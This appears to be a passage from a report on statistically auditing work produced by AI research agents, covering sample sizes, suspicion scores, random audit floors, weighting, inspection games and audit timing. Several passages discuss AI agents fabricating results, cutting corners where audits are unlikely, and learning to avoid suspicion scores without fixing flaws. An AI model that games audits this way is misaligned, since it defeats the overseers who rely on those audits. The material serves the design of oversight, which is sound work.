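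Some outputs in the sample may be impossible to audit because their logs are missing. Replacing them with outputs that have complete logs would bias the result, since an agent that loses its logs may also make more mistakes. The PCAOB tells auditors to ask whether their conclusion would change if every unexamined item were wrong. If three of 60 sampled outputs can't be audited, treating them as flawed adds 5 percentage points to the sample's error rate.

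A laboratory can also mislead itself by restarting its count of clean audits whenever it finds a flaw. If 12% of outputs were flawed, 60 audits planned in advance would all come back clean only 5% of the time. But a laboratory that restarted its count this way and kept auditing for a year would have about a 75% chance of seeing 60 clean audits in a row at some point.

### How much the number of outputs matters

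The laboratory never audits the same output twice, which statisticians call sampling without replacement. Each time the experts find an output sound, flawed outputs make up a slightly larger share of the rest, so the chance of finding a flaw is a little higher than the simple formula gives. If 4 of 200 outputs are flawed, ten random audits have an 18.7% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 18.3% under the formula.

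The finite-population correction matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the whole. In IPPC's tables, the required sample is 114 units for a very large shipment, 111 for a shipment of 2,000 and 87 for a shipment of 200. A laboratory whose agents become fifty times as productive can therefore keep the same ceiling on its flaw rate with almost the same number of audits. For the same reason, "audit 5% of everything" is a poor rule. It requires ten audits for 200 outputs and 500 for 10,000, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how much the agents produced.

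But at a 2% flaw rate, the number of flawed outputs rises from 4 in a week with 200 outputs to 200 in a week with 10,000. Auditing a fixed number of outputs each week does not reduce it.

### Sampling each type of research separately

A random sample of mixed research may contain few outputs of the type that most needs checking. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the outputs into groups and drawing randomly from each. IPPC says stratified sampling almost always improves detection, and PCAOB says it can reduce the sample size an auditor needs if the items within each group are alike.

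In this example, half the laboratory's outputs are crisp and half are fuzzy. In the crisp half, 1% are flawed and auditors catch 70% of the flaws. In the fuzzy half, 3% are flawed and auditors catch 30%. Overall, 2% of outputs are still flawed and auditors still catch 40% of the flaws. If the experts audit 30 outputs from each half and find no flaws, the upper bound on the flaw rate is about 14% for crisp work and 32% for fuzzy work. A single figure of 12% for the whole laboratory would hide that difference. It would also be too low, because the same clean audits would be compatible with an overall flaw rate of 16% if all the flaws were in the fuzzy half.

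Auditors are less likely to spot flaws in fuzzy work, so the remedy is to audit more of it. With 42 audits of fuzzy work and 18 of crisp work, the overall bound falls back to about 12%, whichever half contains the flaws. This reason for unequal sampling would apply even if the two kinds of work were equally likely to be flawed, so it is separate from suspicion of particular outputs.

### Sampling by what depends on an output

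Some outputs matter far more than others, just as a false invoice for a million dollars matters more than one for ten dollars. Financial auditors often handle this with monetary-unit sampling. They draw recorded dollars at random and examine the transactions those dollars belong to, so a transaction's chance of selection is proportional to its size. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), errors in accounts and election counts are usually zero or small but occasionally large, which makes some statistical shortcuts very inaccurate.

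*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to draw conclusions from a random sample. An auditor wants to estimate, within a chosen margin, what share of a company's recorded money is misstated. To be completely certain, the auditor would have to examine transactions from the largest down until the rest added up to less than the margin. An auditor who accepts a small chance of error can draw transactions at random and stop much earlier.

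In this method, the auditor imagines a gambler for each possible value of the misstated share. Each gambler starts with one dollar and bets on every audit result at odds that would be fair if that value were true. If it is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The auditor can therefore discard every value whose gambler reaches 20 dollars, and stop when the remaining values are close enough together. Because the 5% limit covers the whole course of the betting, the auditor can check the results after every transaction without raising the chance of discarding the true value above 5%.

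A research laboratory could weight each output by the amount of later work that relies on it, instead of by dollars. Suppose a tenth of the outputs, 20 a week, support 80% of the later work. If the laboratory draws audits in proportion to that support, about eight of its ten weekly audits go to these 20 outputs and two to the other 180. After six clean weeks, the upper bound on the share of later work that rests on flawed outputs is again about 12%. If every output had the same chance of being audited, 60 clean audits would be consistent with as many as 146 flawed outputs among the 1,200 produced. These could include all 120 of the most heavily used outputs, in which case more than 80% of the later work would rest on flawed outputs.

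But the laboratory learns little about the less-used outputs, which get only 12 of the 60 audits. If all 12 are clean, as many as 55% of those outputs could still be flawed. Accountants also have the advantage of knowing an invoice's value when they draw the sample. The laboratory may not know how much will depend on a research result until people have started using it, so it has to guess, or draw again from older outputs as their importance grows.

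The PCAOB adds that an auditor should examine every item in which an error could by itself exceed the total misstatement the auditor is prepared to tolerate, and sample the others. Applying this rule to research guarantees that such items are audited, but not that the audit will find a flaw, so an audit alone is not enough to protect a particular decision.

### Outputs that fail together

The formula is least reliable when outputs share a cause of failure. For example, all 200 outputs in a week might use the same test questions to measure deception. If the questions don't measure deception, all 200 conclusions are worthless, and ten audits would check the same questions ten times.

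If the laboratory writes new questions every week and each set has a 2% chance of being faulty, the average flaw rate is still 2%, but six weeks contain only six independent cases. Ten auditors who each have a separate 40% chance of noticing a fault are almost certain to catch a faulty set. Even so, the chance of finding a flaw in six weeks falls from 38% to 11%, because most six-week periods contain no faulty set. When a set is faulty, it ruins 200 outputs at once. After six weeks in which auditors find no flaws, the 95% upper bound on the rate of faulty sets is 39%, instead of the 12% that 60 independent audits would give.

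Shared blind spots among auditors make this worse. If the ten auditors either all notice a faulty set or all miss it, each week gives only one 40% chance of detection, and the bound after six weeks with no faults found is 98%.

According to IPPC, clustering always makes an infestation harder for plant inspectors to find, but it usually has little effect on the sample size they need. Flaws are probably much more tightly clustered in the work of research agents that reuse one another's code, data and tests than insects are in boxes of fruit. IPPC also says that inspectors usually don't know how clustered the pests are. A laboratory is better placed to know how clustered its flaws are, because it can record which tests, datasets and code each output used.

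A laboratory that records which outputs rely on the same evaluation can spread its audits across those groups. For example, suppose 1,200 outputs fall into 60 groups of 20, each group relies on a separate evaluation, and a faulty evaluation ruins its whole group. If 2% of the evaluations are faulty, 60 audits spread over all 60 groups have the usual 38% chance of finding a flaw, while 60 audits confined to three groups have a 6% chance. The laboratory can also audit the evaluations themselves, so that six hours spent checking the test questions apply to every output in a group.

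### Many short audits or a few long ones

The laboratory could use its 60 weekly hours for ten six-hour audits or 60 one-hour audits. Halving the length of an audit doubles the number that fit in those hours, so the best length for random sampling is the one with the highest sensitivity per hour. That length depends on how sensitivity increases with the length of the audit.

The table compares two assumptions over six weeks, or 360 hours. Both are set so that a six-hour audit has the usual 40% sensitivity. Under the first, an auditor who hasn't yet found the flaw is equally likely to find it in any hour. Under the second, the auditor needs two hours to understand the output before they can find anything.

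| Length of audit | Number of audits | Chance of finding a flaw, no reading time | Chance of finding a flaw, two hours' reading first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 360 | 44% | 0% |
| 3 hours | 120 | 42% | 25% |
| 6 hours | 60 | 38% | 38% |
| 12 hours | 30 | 32% | 35% |

If auditors need no time to read before they can find errors, the first hour is the most productive, so shorter audits find more. When reading time is included, one-hour audits are useless and the best length is about seven hours. Research is probably closer to the second case, since an auditor has to understand an experiment before judging it. In the DiscoveryAgent trial, reviewers without AI tools found almost nothing in an hour. This is consistent with a long reading time, but the errors may also have been hard to find.

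Running more, shorter audits also produces more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, 360 audits produce about 35, compared with 6 from 60 audits. Investigating each of the 35 for six hours would take 210 hours, more than half the budget, while the shorter audits would raise the chance of finding a flaw only from 38% to 44%.

Arms-control theorists have studied a similar choice. Motivated by nuclear inspections, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort*, asked how an inspector with fixed resources should divide them among several parties that might break a rule. They found that the inspector should spread the effort if each additional unit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, and concentrate it on one party chosen at random if each additional unit adds more. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov,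 Passi and Yang, 2013) describes their model as a game with one inspector and two parties, in which inspections can miss violations.

Random choice matters because a party that knew it would escape inspection could cheat freely. Most research flaws are accidents, which the prospect of inspection doesn't deter, but random choice still keeps the sample representative. The case with two hours of reading doesn't exactly fit either half of the result, because the returns to auditing time rise at first and then diminish. In that case, the laboratory should choose outputs at random, give each enough time to get past the reading, and move on once the next hour would be more useful on another output.

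### Long outputs with few errors

The same problem occurs within a single output. A long research report may contain 80 claims, and its auditor may have time to check only five. Bańka and Chudziak's *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a paper on "bounded verification", calculates how much a reader should trust a document that has passed such a partial check.

In their model, a document is either reliable or contains a fixed number of false claims. A checker picks some claims at random, never misjudges one, and passes the document if all of them are true. Let *q* be the chance that an unreliable document passes. If the reader initially considers both kinds equally likely, a document that passes is reliable with probability 1 / (1 + *q*).

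Suppose a flawed document contains two false claims and a checker examines five claims at random. If the document has 10 claims, the check misses both false ones with probability *q* = 22%, and a pass raises the reader's confidence that the document is sound from 50% to 82%. If it has 80 claims, *q* is 88% and confidence rises only to 53%. Adding true claims therefore makes a flawed document more likely to pass and a pass less informative. For a pass to raise confidence to 80%, the checker must examine 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

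This is consistent with the earlier result that a sample need not grow with the population, because that result concerns the *rate* of errors. A fixed sample can limit the rate however large the document is, but if the *number* of errors is fixed and small, the sample is less likely to include any given one in a longer document. When Bańka and Chudziak kept errors at 20% of all claims, confidence after a pass fell only from 82% to 76% as the document grew from 10 to 80 claims. The same applies to a collection of outputs. If exactly one of the laboratory's 1,200 outputs were flawed, 60 random audits at 40% sensitivity would have a 2% chance of finding it.

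Bańka and Chudziak also tested the model on artificial documents assembled from claims in FEVEROUS, a dataset that labels each claim as supported by evidence or not. The results closely matched the predictions, but this was guaranteed because the checker read the labels. Real checkers make mistakes, and if the checker of the 80-claim document caught only 40% of the false claims it examined, a pass would raise confidence only from 50% to 51%.

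Whether 82% confidence is enough depends on the stakes. If the harm from relying on a bad document is four times the benefit of relying on a good one, then under the model a document should be accepted only when confidence is above 80%. After five checks, the ten-claim document would meet that threshold but the 80-claim document would not. Bańka and Chudziak suggest scaling the checking with the number of claims, or limiting the length of what the AI writes.

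An expert auditor can do better than one who checks claims at random, because the claims in a research report are not equally important. In the report on the training method that reduces deception, the conclusion may depend on six of the 80 claims, such as how the experiment measured deception and which models it compared. An auditor who identifies and checks all six does not need to check the other 74. An agent that lists the six at the top of its report saves the auditor time, but the auditor still has to check that the list is complete.

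## Directing audits by suspicion

A laboratory can give each output a *suspicion score*, a number from a model or a person that ranks outputs by how likely they are to be flawed, and audit the highest-scoring outputs first. If the scores are at all informative, this finds more flaws per audit than random sampling does. However, the laboratory learns nothing about the outputs that the scores rate as safe.

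### Where suspicion scores come from

The simplest scores come from fixed checks that a computer runs on every output, such as whether each number in a report matches the results file. A language model can also read the output and list what looks wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested both on CrossAudit, a product that uses one company's model to check work by another company's model.

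The fixed checks flagged all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the results file or the run log. They flagged none of the 25 fabrications in which the report, results file and run log all contained the same wrong result, but the model flagged 23 of them. For datasets with planted faults, a fixed validator flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. A score that combines both methods therefore covers more kinds of flaw than either alone. These results come from one researcher and one product, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

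A model's suspicion also depends on how people word the request. When Dong gave the model a whole scientific problem along with code for one step of it, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings. It sometimes objected that the step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task around that step, the model flagged 36.0% of the same correct programs, and the share of defective programs it flagged fell from 87.7% to 72.8%.

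With the rewritten task and only one reading, the model flagged 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones. If those rates held in the running example, where about 4 of each week's 200 outputs are flawed, the model would flag 2 or 3 flawed outputs and about 39 sound ones. About 6% of the flagged outputs would then be flawed, three times the overall rate. If the experts spent their ten weekly audits on flagged outputs, they would catch a flaw about every four weeks instead of every twelve.

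Suspicion may be a weaker guide to safety research, where the best language model that Shenoy and colleagues tested had an AUROC of about 0.74. That would still be useful. If the suspicion scores of sound and flawed outputs followed bell curves of equal width, the ten most suspicious of 200 outputs would contain 0.9 flawed ones on average, compared with 0.2 in a random ten.

### Going down the ranking

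In *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) built on William Press's work on security screening and worked out how to use such scores when exactly one item in a population is bad. Each item *i* has a known probability *pᵢ* of being the bad one, and the inspector wants to find it with as few inspections as possible on average.

If the inspector has a list of the items and can inspect them in any order, it is best to go from most to least suspicious. In any other order, some less suspicious item comes just before a more suspicious one, and swapping the two lowers the average number of inspections.

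For a numerical example, assume that exactly one of a week's 200 outputs is flawed and that an audit always recognises it. Ten suspicious outputs share half the probability, which gives each of them 5%. The other 190 share the other half, or about 0.26% each. (This is a better score than the one above. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would need an AUROC of nearly 0.9.)

If the flawed output is among the ten, an auditor who follows the ranking reaches it after 5.5 audits on average. If it is among the others, the auditor needs 105.5. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 55.5 audits. Auditing in random order without repeats would take 100.5 on average.

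Real laboratories have more than one flawed output and a fixed number of audits. The ranking rule still works if the aim is to find as many flaws as possible. An audit of output *i* finds a flaw with probability *pᵢsᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is the sensitivity for that output, so a laboratory with ten audits should choose the ten outputs with the highest values of *pᵢsᵢ*. If some flaws would do more harm than others, it can also multiply each value by the harm that output's flaw would do.

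Good scores can greatly reduce the number of audits needed. In a model of farm disease in *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance*, inspectors needed to visit 184 farms for a 95% chance of finding the disease if they knew each farm's true risk of undiscovered infection, compared with 945 if they chose farms at random. Targeting still helped when the inspectors knew the risk of only 20% of the farms.

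### The square-root rule

Sometimes nobody keeps a list of what has already been checked. Hoogstrate and Klaassen give the example of police looking for a bank robber's red car. Patrols that don't tell each other which cars they have stopped may stop the same innocent driver several times. A laboratory would have the same problem if several teams spot-checked outputs without a shared record.

Each inspection is then a random draw that picks item *i* with probability *qᵢ*, regardless of earlier draws. If item *i* is the bad one, finding it takes 1/*qᵢ* draws on average, so the overall average is the sum of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ*. This sum is lowest when *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*, a choice between uniform draws and draws in proportion to suspicion. Drawing in proportion to suspicion (*qᵢ* = *pᵢ*) makes every term equal to 1, so the average is the number of items, the same as with uniform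 draws.

In the example, a suspicious output is 19 times as likely to be flawed as one of the others. Under the square-root rule, auditors draw it only about 4.4 times as often (√19). The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Average audits if the flawed output is suspicious | Average audits if it is not | Overall average | Chance of reaching it within ten audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down the ranking | 5.5 | 105.5 | 55.5 | 50% |
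| Random order, no repeats | 100.5 | 100.5 | 100.5 | 5% |
| Square-root draws | 54 | 234 | 144 | 11% |
| Uniform draws | 200 | 200 | 200 | 5% |
| Draws in proportion to suspicion | 20 | 380 | 200 | 21% |

Proportional draws do badly on average because half of them go to the ten suspicious outputs. If all ten are sound, the auditors keep rechecking them instead of finding the flawed output. The square-root rule reduces these repeats, and a shared record of past audits eliminates them. With a record, the laboratory can follow the ranking, which cuts the average number of audits needed to reach the flawed output from 144 under the square-root rule to 55.5.

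The last column shows that the best rule depends on the aim. The square-root rule minimises the average length of a search that continues until it succeeds. But if the laboratory stops after ten audits, proportional draws are about twice as likely to have reached the flawed output. Hoogstrate and Klaassen report a similar objection by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who argued that when inspections are limited, inspectors should minimise the chance that the culprit gets through.

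### Imperfect audits and second visits

Real auditors miss flaws. For random draws without a record, Hoogstrate and Klaassen's formula then becomes

*qᵢ* proportional to √(*pᵢ*/*sᵢ*).

If every audit has a sensitivity of 40%, the weights stay the same and the average search in the example grows from 144 to 359 audits. If sensitivity varies, auditors should draw outputs with hard-to-see flaws more often. Suppose a crisp output and a fuzzy one are equally suspicious, but audits catch 70% of flaws in the crisp one and 30% in the fuzzy one. Auditors should draw the fuzzy one about 1.5 times as often, since they will probably need several attempts to find a flaw in it.

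An auditor with a list should do the opposite and take the crisp output first, because an audit of it is more likely to succeed. The list also lets the auditor decide when to return to an output that has already passed. After *m* audits of output *i* have found nothing, the next audit is worth

*pᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*)ᵐ*sᵢ*,

and the auditor should always choose the output with the highest value. At 40% sensitivity, each pass multiplies the value of another audit by 0.6. In the example, the ten suspicious outputs start out so far ahead that each of them should get six audits before any of the other 190 gets its first.

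That would use six weeks of the laboratory's budget on one week's outputs. If ten equally suspicious outputs arrive every week, the experts will find more flaws by auditing the new ones than by auditing the old ones again, as with random audits. If the experts share blind spots, a second audit would be even less useful.

### Why every output needs some chance of an audit

All these rules assume that the probabilities are correct. An uninformative score does little harm, because following it amounts to choosing at random, but a score that is systematically low for one kind of flaw is dangerous. In Dong's test, for instance, the fixed checks flagged none of the fabrications in which all the records agreed. A laboratory that ranked outputs only by those checks would put such fabrications at the bottom of its list every week.

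It would also have trouble discovering its mistake. A laboratory that audits only suspicious outputs never learns how many flaws it is missing among the rest. Late evidence helps if it arrives for every output, as the running example assumes, but in practice some results are never replicated or put to serious use.

The usual remedy is a *random floor*, a minimum probability of audit for every output, however unsuspicious it looks. Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to choose some cases at random, so that the organisation can track trends.

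Suppose the laboratory spends eight of its ten weekly audits on the 20 most suspicious outputs and two on the other 180, drawing at random within each group. An output in the larger group then has a 1 in 90 chance of being audited. If two of those 180 are flawed each week, the auditors will examine one of the flawed outputs about every 45 weeks. Since they recognise only 40% of flaws, they will catch one about every two years.

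So the floor offers almost no protection against a particular flaw, but it can reveal a widespread problem. If a new agent caused flaws in 10% of the unsuspicious outputs, the two weekly audits would catch a flaw about every twelve weeks. Until then, the laboratory could use the clean audits to put an upper bound on the flaw rate in that group.

### Estimating the flaw rate from unequal audits

Suppose the laboratory again audits eight of the 20 suspicious outputs and two of the other 180, and that two outputs in each group are flawed. The overall flaw rate is 2%, but on average about 8% of the audited outputs will be flawed, because most of the audits go to suspicious outputs. If the laboratory treated the audits as a random sample, it would overestimate its flaw rate about fourfold.

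Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each flaw as one divided by its output's chance of selection. A suspicious output has an 8 in 20 chance, so a flaw there stands for 2.5 flawed outputs. Any other output has a 2 in 180 chance, so a flaw there stands for 90. If audits recognised every flaw, the average estimate would be

(8 × 2/20) × 2.5 + (2 × 2/180) × 90 = 2 + 2 = 4,

which is the true number. The method is unbiased even if the suspicion scores are wrong, since it relies only on the known chances of selection. It would fail without a random floor, because an output with no chance of an audit cannot get a weight.

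Directing audits by suspicion makes the weekly estimate noisier, with a standard deviation of 13.4 flawed outputs compared with 8.7 for ten uniformly random audits. In most weeks the auditors find no flaw in the larger group, and the estimate is 0, 2.5 or 5. About once in 45 weeks they find one, and the estimate jumps by 90. Averaging over a year would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.9. Targeting also lets the auditors examine four times as many flawed outputs as they would by auditing at random.

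The estimate also has to account for auditors' errors. If auditors catch only 40% of flaws, the laboratory has to divide by 0.40, so each flaw found in the larger group counts as 225 flawed outputs. False alarms get the same weights as real flaws. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, two audits a week of unsuspicious outputs produce an average of one false alarm every five weeks, and an uncorrected estimate would count it as at least 90 flawed outputs. The laboratory should therefore confirm these flags before using them, or subtract the expected number of false alarms.

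Tax authorities have the same two aims. The US Internal Revenue Service audits some returns to recover unpaid tax and a separate random sample to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues asked whether a single set of audits could do both. They took returns that the agency had audited at random between 2006 and 2014 and simulated an auditor who could examine only 600 a year, out of more than 10,000, and who saw each result a year late.

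Their own method sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, draws more often from the riskier groups and weights each result according to its chance of selection. The table compares one version of this method with three alternatives. The error is the average gap between the estimated and true underpayment per return. The spread is how much the estimate varied between simulations.

| How the auditor chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Error | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
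|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Same, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Risk-weighted draws | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Following the predictions found the most money but gave the most biased estimate. Choosing 10% of the audits at random reduced the money found by about 5% and cut the bias by more than half. The risk-weighted draws almost eliminated the bias and still found more than three times as much money as random audits, but their estimate was much noisier.

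In the two middle rows, a statistical model estimated the underpayment for returns that nobody had audited. Such a model reduces noise by reusing information from earlier years, but it introduces bias if the audited returns differ from the unaudited ones. A laboratory would probably want both kinds of estimate, since a large gap between them would suggest a problem with its scores.

The highest-prediction rule may work less well on AI research than it did on tax returns. Henderson and colleagues suggest that tax returns vary so much that even an auditor who follows the predictions still examines a wide range of them. Research agents that share a model and a code library may produce less varied work, which would leave larger gaps in what the laboratory knows.

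### Testing whether suspicion is justified

Organisations often inspect the cases they find suspicious without testing whether the others are any better. The TEMPER study tested this in three cancer trials (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018, *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*). Staff at the trials' headquarters used warning signs called triggers, such as missing data forms or departures from the trial's rules, to decide which hospitals and clinics to visit. The researchers matched each site that had a high trigger score with a similar site that had a low score and visited both, usually within four weeks of each other.

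Across 42 pairs, the visits found serious new problems at 88.1% of the triggered sites and 81.0% of the others. The difference was 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 23, so the study gave no clear evidence that the triggers worked. Problems were so common in both groups that visits to almost any choice of sites would have found some.

Many of the problems concerned re-consent, in which patients sign again after the trial's information changes. Before the first analysis, a committee that did not know which sites were triggered had recommended a second comparison that excluded re-consent problems. That comparison found serious problems at 85.7% of triggered sites and 59.5% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The triggers may therefore have predicted some kinds of problem. However, triggered visits involved more staff and more consent-form checks,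 which could explain part of the difference.

Better triggers might do more. In *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020) judged that staff could in theory have prevented 306 of the 312 serious findings from TEMPER's visits, or detected them without a visit. A log of when patients had signed new consent forms, together with a deadline for signing, would have dealt with about half. This was a best case, because the review did not test the proposed measures or estimate the cost of using them all. Similarly, the laboratory could stop auditing by hand for any flaw that a simple check on every output can catch.

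A laboratory would struggle to copy TEMPER's design because flaws in the laboratory's outputs are much rarer than the problems in TEMPER. Suppose 6% of suspicious outputs and 2% of the others are flawed. Auditing 42 of each would take more than eight weeks. If the experts catch 40% of flaws, they would expect to find about one among the suspicious outputs and 0.3 among the others, a difference too small to show whether the score worked. Planting errors would test the score faster, but only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

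Scores based on past inspections can reflect the inspectors' habits. Chicago's data scientists built a model that predicted which restaurants would have critical food-safety violations. They tested it by reordering two months of past inspections to put the riskiest restaurants first. In that order, inspectors would have found the violations seven days sooner on average.

The city inspects its restaurants regularly, so the score only affects when an inspector arrives. The laboratory audits one output in twenty, so an output that it wrongly ranks low will probably never be audited.

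In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) found that the Chicago model relied heavily on who would carry out the inspection. The strictest group of inspectors reported critical violations in 41% of their visits and the most lenient in 2.5%. Comparing restaurants that different groups had visited showed that this gap came more from the inspectors than from the restaurants. The model therefore moved the strict inspectors' visits forward, and residents of areas with lenient inspectors waited longer for inspections. Leaving out the inspector's identity when making predictions reduced the problem, as did reordering each inspector's visits separately.

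The same could happen with research auditors, who also differ in strictness. Since most flags from random audits are false alarms, a score trained on them would mostly predict which outputs look odd to auditors despite being sound.

A laboratory can also miss harmful models if it relies on average scores and summary reports. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues asked a human auditor at Anthropic to identify which of five AI models had been trained to do openly harmful work. An automated agent had produced and scored about 2,100 test transcripts. Its average scores and summary reports exposed only one of the three harmful models. But its individual scores were mostly right, and the auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours, largely by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

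The averages failed because a few alarming transcripts barely changed a mean taken over thousands. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score five points higher than the rest, the average rises by only about 0.05. Similarly, one faulty line of code can ruin the conclusion of a research output even when thousands of other lines are fine, so the output's suspicion score should depend on its worst part. The exercise covered only five models, none trained to hide what it was doing, and a single auditor judged them all.

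### Authors who anticipate the audit

So far the flaws have been accidents, unaffected by how the auditors search for them. But an author who knows how the laboratory chooses its audits might cut corners where nobody will look. Economists and arms-control theorists study this situation as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to break a rule.

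In the simplest inspection game, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues explain, neither side can settle on one choice. An inspector who always inspects wastes effort because the other side complies, but one who never inspects lets the other side gain by breaking the rule. Each side therefore acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. In some versions, a heavier penalty doesn't reduce violations in the long run because the inspector responds by inspecting less. A laboratory that always does ten audits a week avoids this effect.

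Breaking a rule stops paying when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. For research audits, this means

audit probability × sensitivity × chance that the consequence still applies × penalty > gain.

The third factor matters when consequences come late. In the running example, a random audit policy gives each output a 5% chance of an audit, and the audit has a 40% chance of finding the flaw. If the consequence is immediate, the penalty has to exceed 1/(0.05 × 0.40) = 50 times the gain. (In the version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues it is 49 times, because a violator who is caught also loses the gain.)

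If the consequence comes six weeks later, and each week the laboratory has a 90% chance of continuing to use the model that produced the output, the chance that the model is still in use is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The required penalty then rises to about 94 times the gain. But waiting might also improve the audit. If late evidence raised its sensitivity to 80%, the required penalty would fall to 47 times the gain, slightly less than with no delay.

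Directing audits by suspicion makes deterrence uneven. With eight audits for the 20 most suspicious outputs and two for the other 180, an immediate penalty has to be 6.25 times the gain to deter authors in the first group and 225 times the gain in the second. Without a minimum rate of random audits, no penalty would deter an author who knew how to look unsuspicious, so the laboratory has a reason to keep the details of its suspicion score confidential.

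Penalties also have limits. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), Fallah and Jordan study a client who pays contractors a share of what their work earns and can refuse to pay if an inspection shows that they skipped a safety measure. The contractor also gets nothing if skipping the measure causes visible harm. If such harm is too rare, then without inspections, no share of the earnings is large enough to make the measure worthwhile for contractors. For example, suppose a project earns at most 100, the safety measure costs 5, and skipping it causes visible harm 2% of the time. A contractor who skips it saves 5 and loses at most 2 on average. Late evidence about research will be a similarly weak incentive if most flaws are never discovered.

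Fallah and Jordan also consider contractors who are identical except that some cost more to inspect. The client may stop inspecting many of those and concentrate on the rest, which gives contractors a reason to make inspection difficult. A laboratory that looks for the most flaws per expert hour could create the same incentive, because badly documented outputs take longer to audit and would get lower priority. The laboratory can prevent this by counting missing records as grounds for suspicion, or by refusing to use an output until its records are complete.

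### Whether penalties mean anything for an AI system

The inspection game assumes a player who expects a penalty and wants to avoid it. It is unclear whether that describes a research agent. An agent has no salary to lose, and it may not remember one task when it begins the next. The laboratory may also have replaced the agent's model by the time an audit finds a flaw in its work. If the agent makes a mistake without knowing it, the prospect of a penalty cannot affect what it does.

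Training is the closest thing to a penalty for a model. If developers lower the reward for outputs that fail an audit, the model's later behaviour changes whether or not it anticipates the penalty. But if cutting a corner earns a small extra reward every time and audits expose it 2% of the time, training will favour cutting the corner unless the loss of reward is more than 50 times the gain. A loss that large would be risky when most flags are false alarms, because it would usually fall on sound work. Rewarding agents for low suspicion scores would be worse, since they could learn to avoid whatever raises the score without fixing the flaws.

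People can respond to penalties. Bodkin and colleagues apply the consequences of their audits to the people responsible for the research and to the releases that depend on it. When the responsible staff cannot explain a contribution, they must pause its development and any dependent release until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything, although individuals face no disciplinary action. The staff will probably still be there after six weeks, even if the laboratory has replaced the model.

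Audits are worthwhile even if they deter nobody. When an audit confirms a flaw, the laboratory can withdraw the output, check others that used the same code and warn anyone who has relied on it. The random audits also measure how often such flaws occur. These benefits don't depend on whether the agent that wrote the output would have cared about a penalty, or whether the laboratory still uses that agent.

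## Whether to audit at once, later or in stages

An audit on arrival can stop people from relying on a flawed output six weeks sooner than an audit that waits for late evidence, but in the running example it is only half as likely to find the flaw. The better choice depends mainly on how long the output stays in use.

### The break-even point

Suppose a flawed output does the same amount of harm every week for a useful life of *T* weeks, and call one week of that harm a harm-week. Suppose also that people stop using the output as soon as an audit finds the flaw. An audit on arrival, with sensitivity *s*₀, averts *s*₀*T* harm-weeks on average. An audit after a delay of *D* weeks, with sensitivity *s*₁, averts *s*₁(*T* − *D*), because the first *D* weeks of harm have already happened. Auditing at once is therefore better when *s*₀*T* is greater than *s*₁(*T* − *D*), which is the same as

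*s*₀/*s*₁ > 1 − *D*/*T*.

In the running example *s*₀/*s*₁ is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 and *D* is 6, so the two choices are equal when *T* is 12 weeks.

| Useful life | Harm-weeks averted by auditing at once | Harm-weeks averted by auditing at six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 12 weeks | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 26 weeks | 10.4 | 16.0 |

If the report on the training method that reduces deception will influence only the next few experiments, the laboratory should audit it at once. If the laboratory will use the method to train its models for half a year, auditing later prevents more harm.

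False alarms make waiting more attractive. Suppose the laboratory withdraws every output that an expert flags, and a flawed output does 20 times as much harm each week as a sound one does good. The immediate and late audits both wrongly remove 10% of sound outputs, but the late audit removes them after they have been useful for six weeks. The break-even life then falls from 12 weeks to about 8. If a flawed output did less than about 12 times as much harm as a sound one does good, auditing at once and withdrawing everything flagged would be worse than not auditing.

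A laboratory rarely knows in advance how long an output will stay in use. Suppose each output has the same chance of falling out of use every week. An output still in use after six weeks then has the same average remaining life as a new one. If the laboratory waits and skips outputs that are no longer in use, each audit prevents twice as much harm as an audit on arrival. This holds for any average life, provided enough outputs remain in use to fill the ten weekly audits.

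All this assumes that nobody acts on late evidence until an expert has examined the output again. If a failed replication led everyone to drop a flawed output at week six, a late audit would prevent no harm, while an early one would still prevent 0.40 × 6 = 2.4 harm-weeks.

### Harm that spreads and harm that cannot be undone

The break-even point changes when others build on the flawed output. Suppose one more output builds on it each week, and each does as much harm per week as the original until week *T*. If withdrawing the original also withdraws everything built on it, the break-even life falls from 12 weeks to about 9, because more of the harm comes late enough for an audit at six weeks to prevent it.

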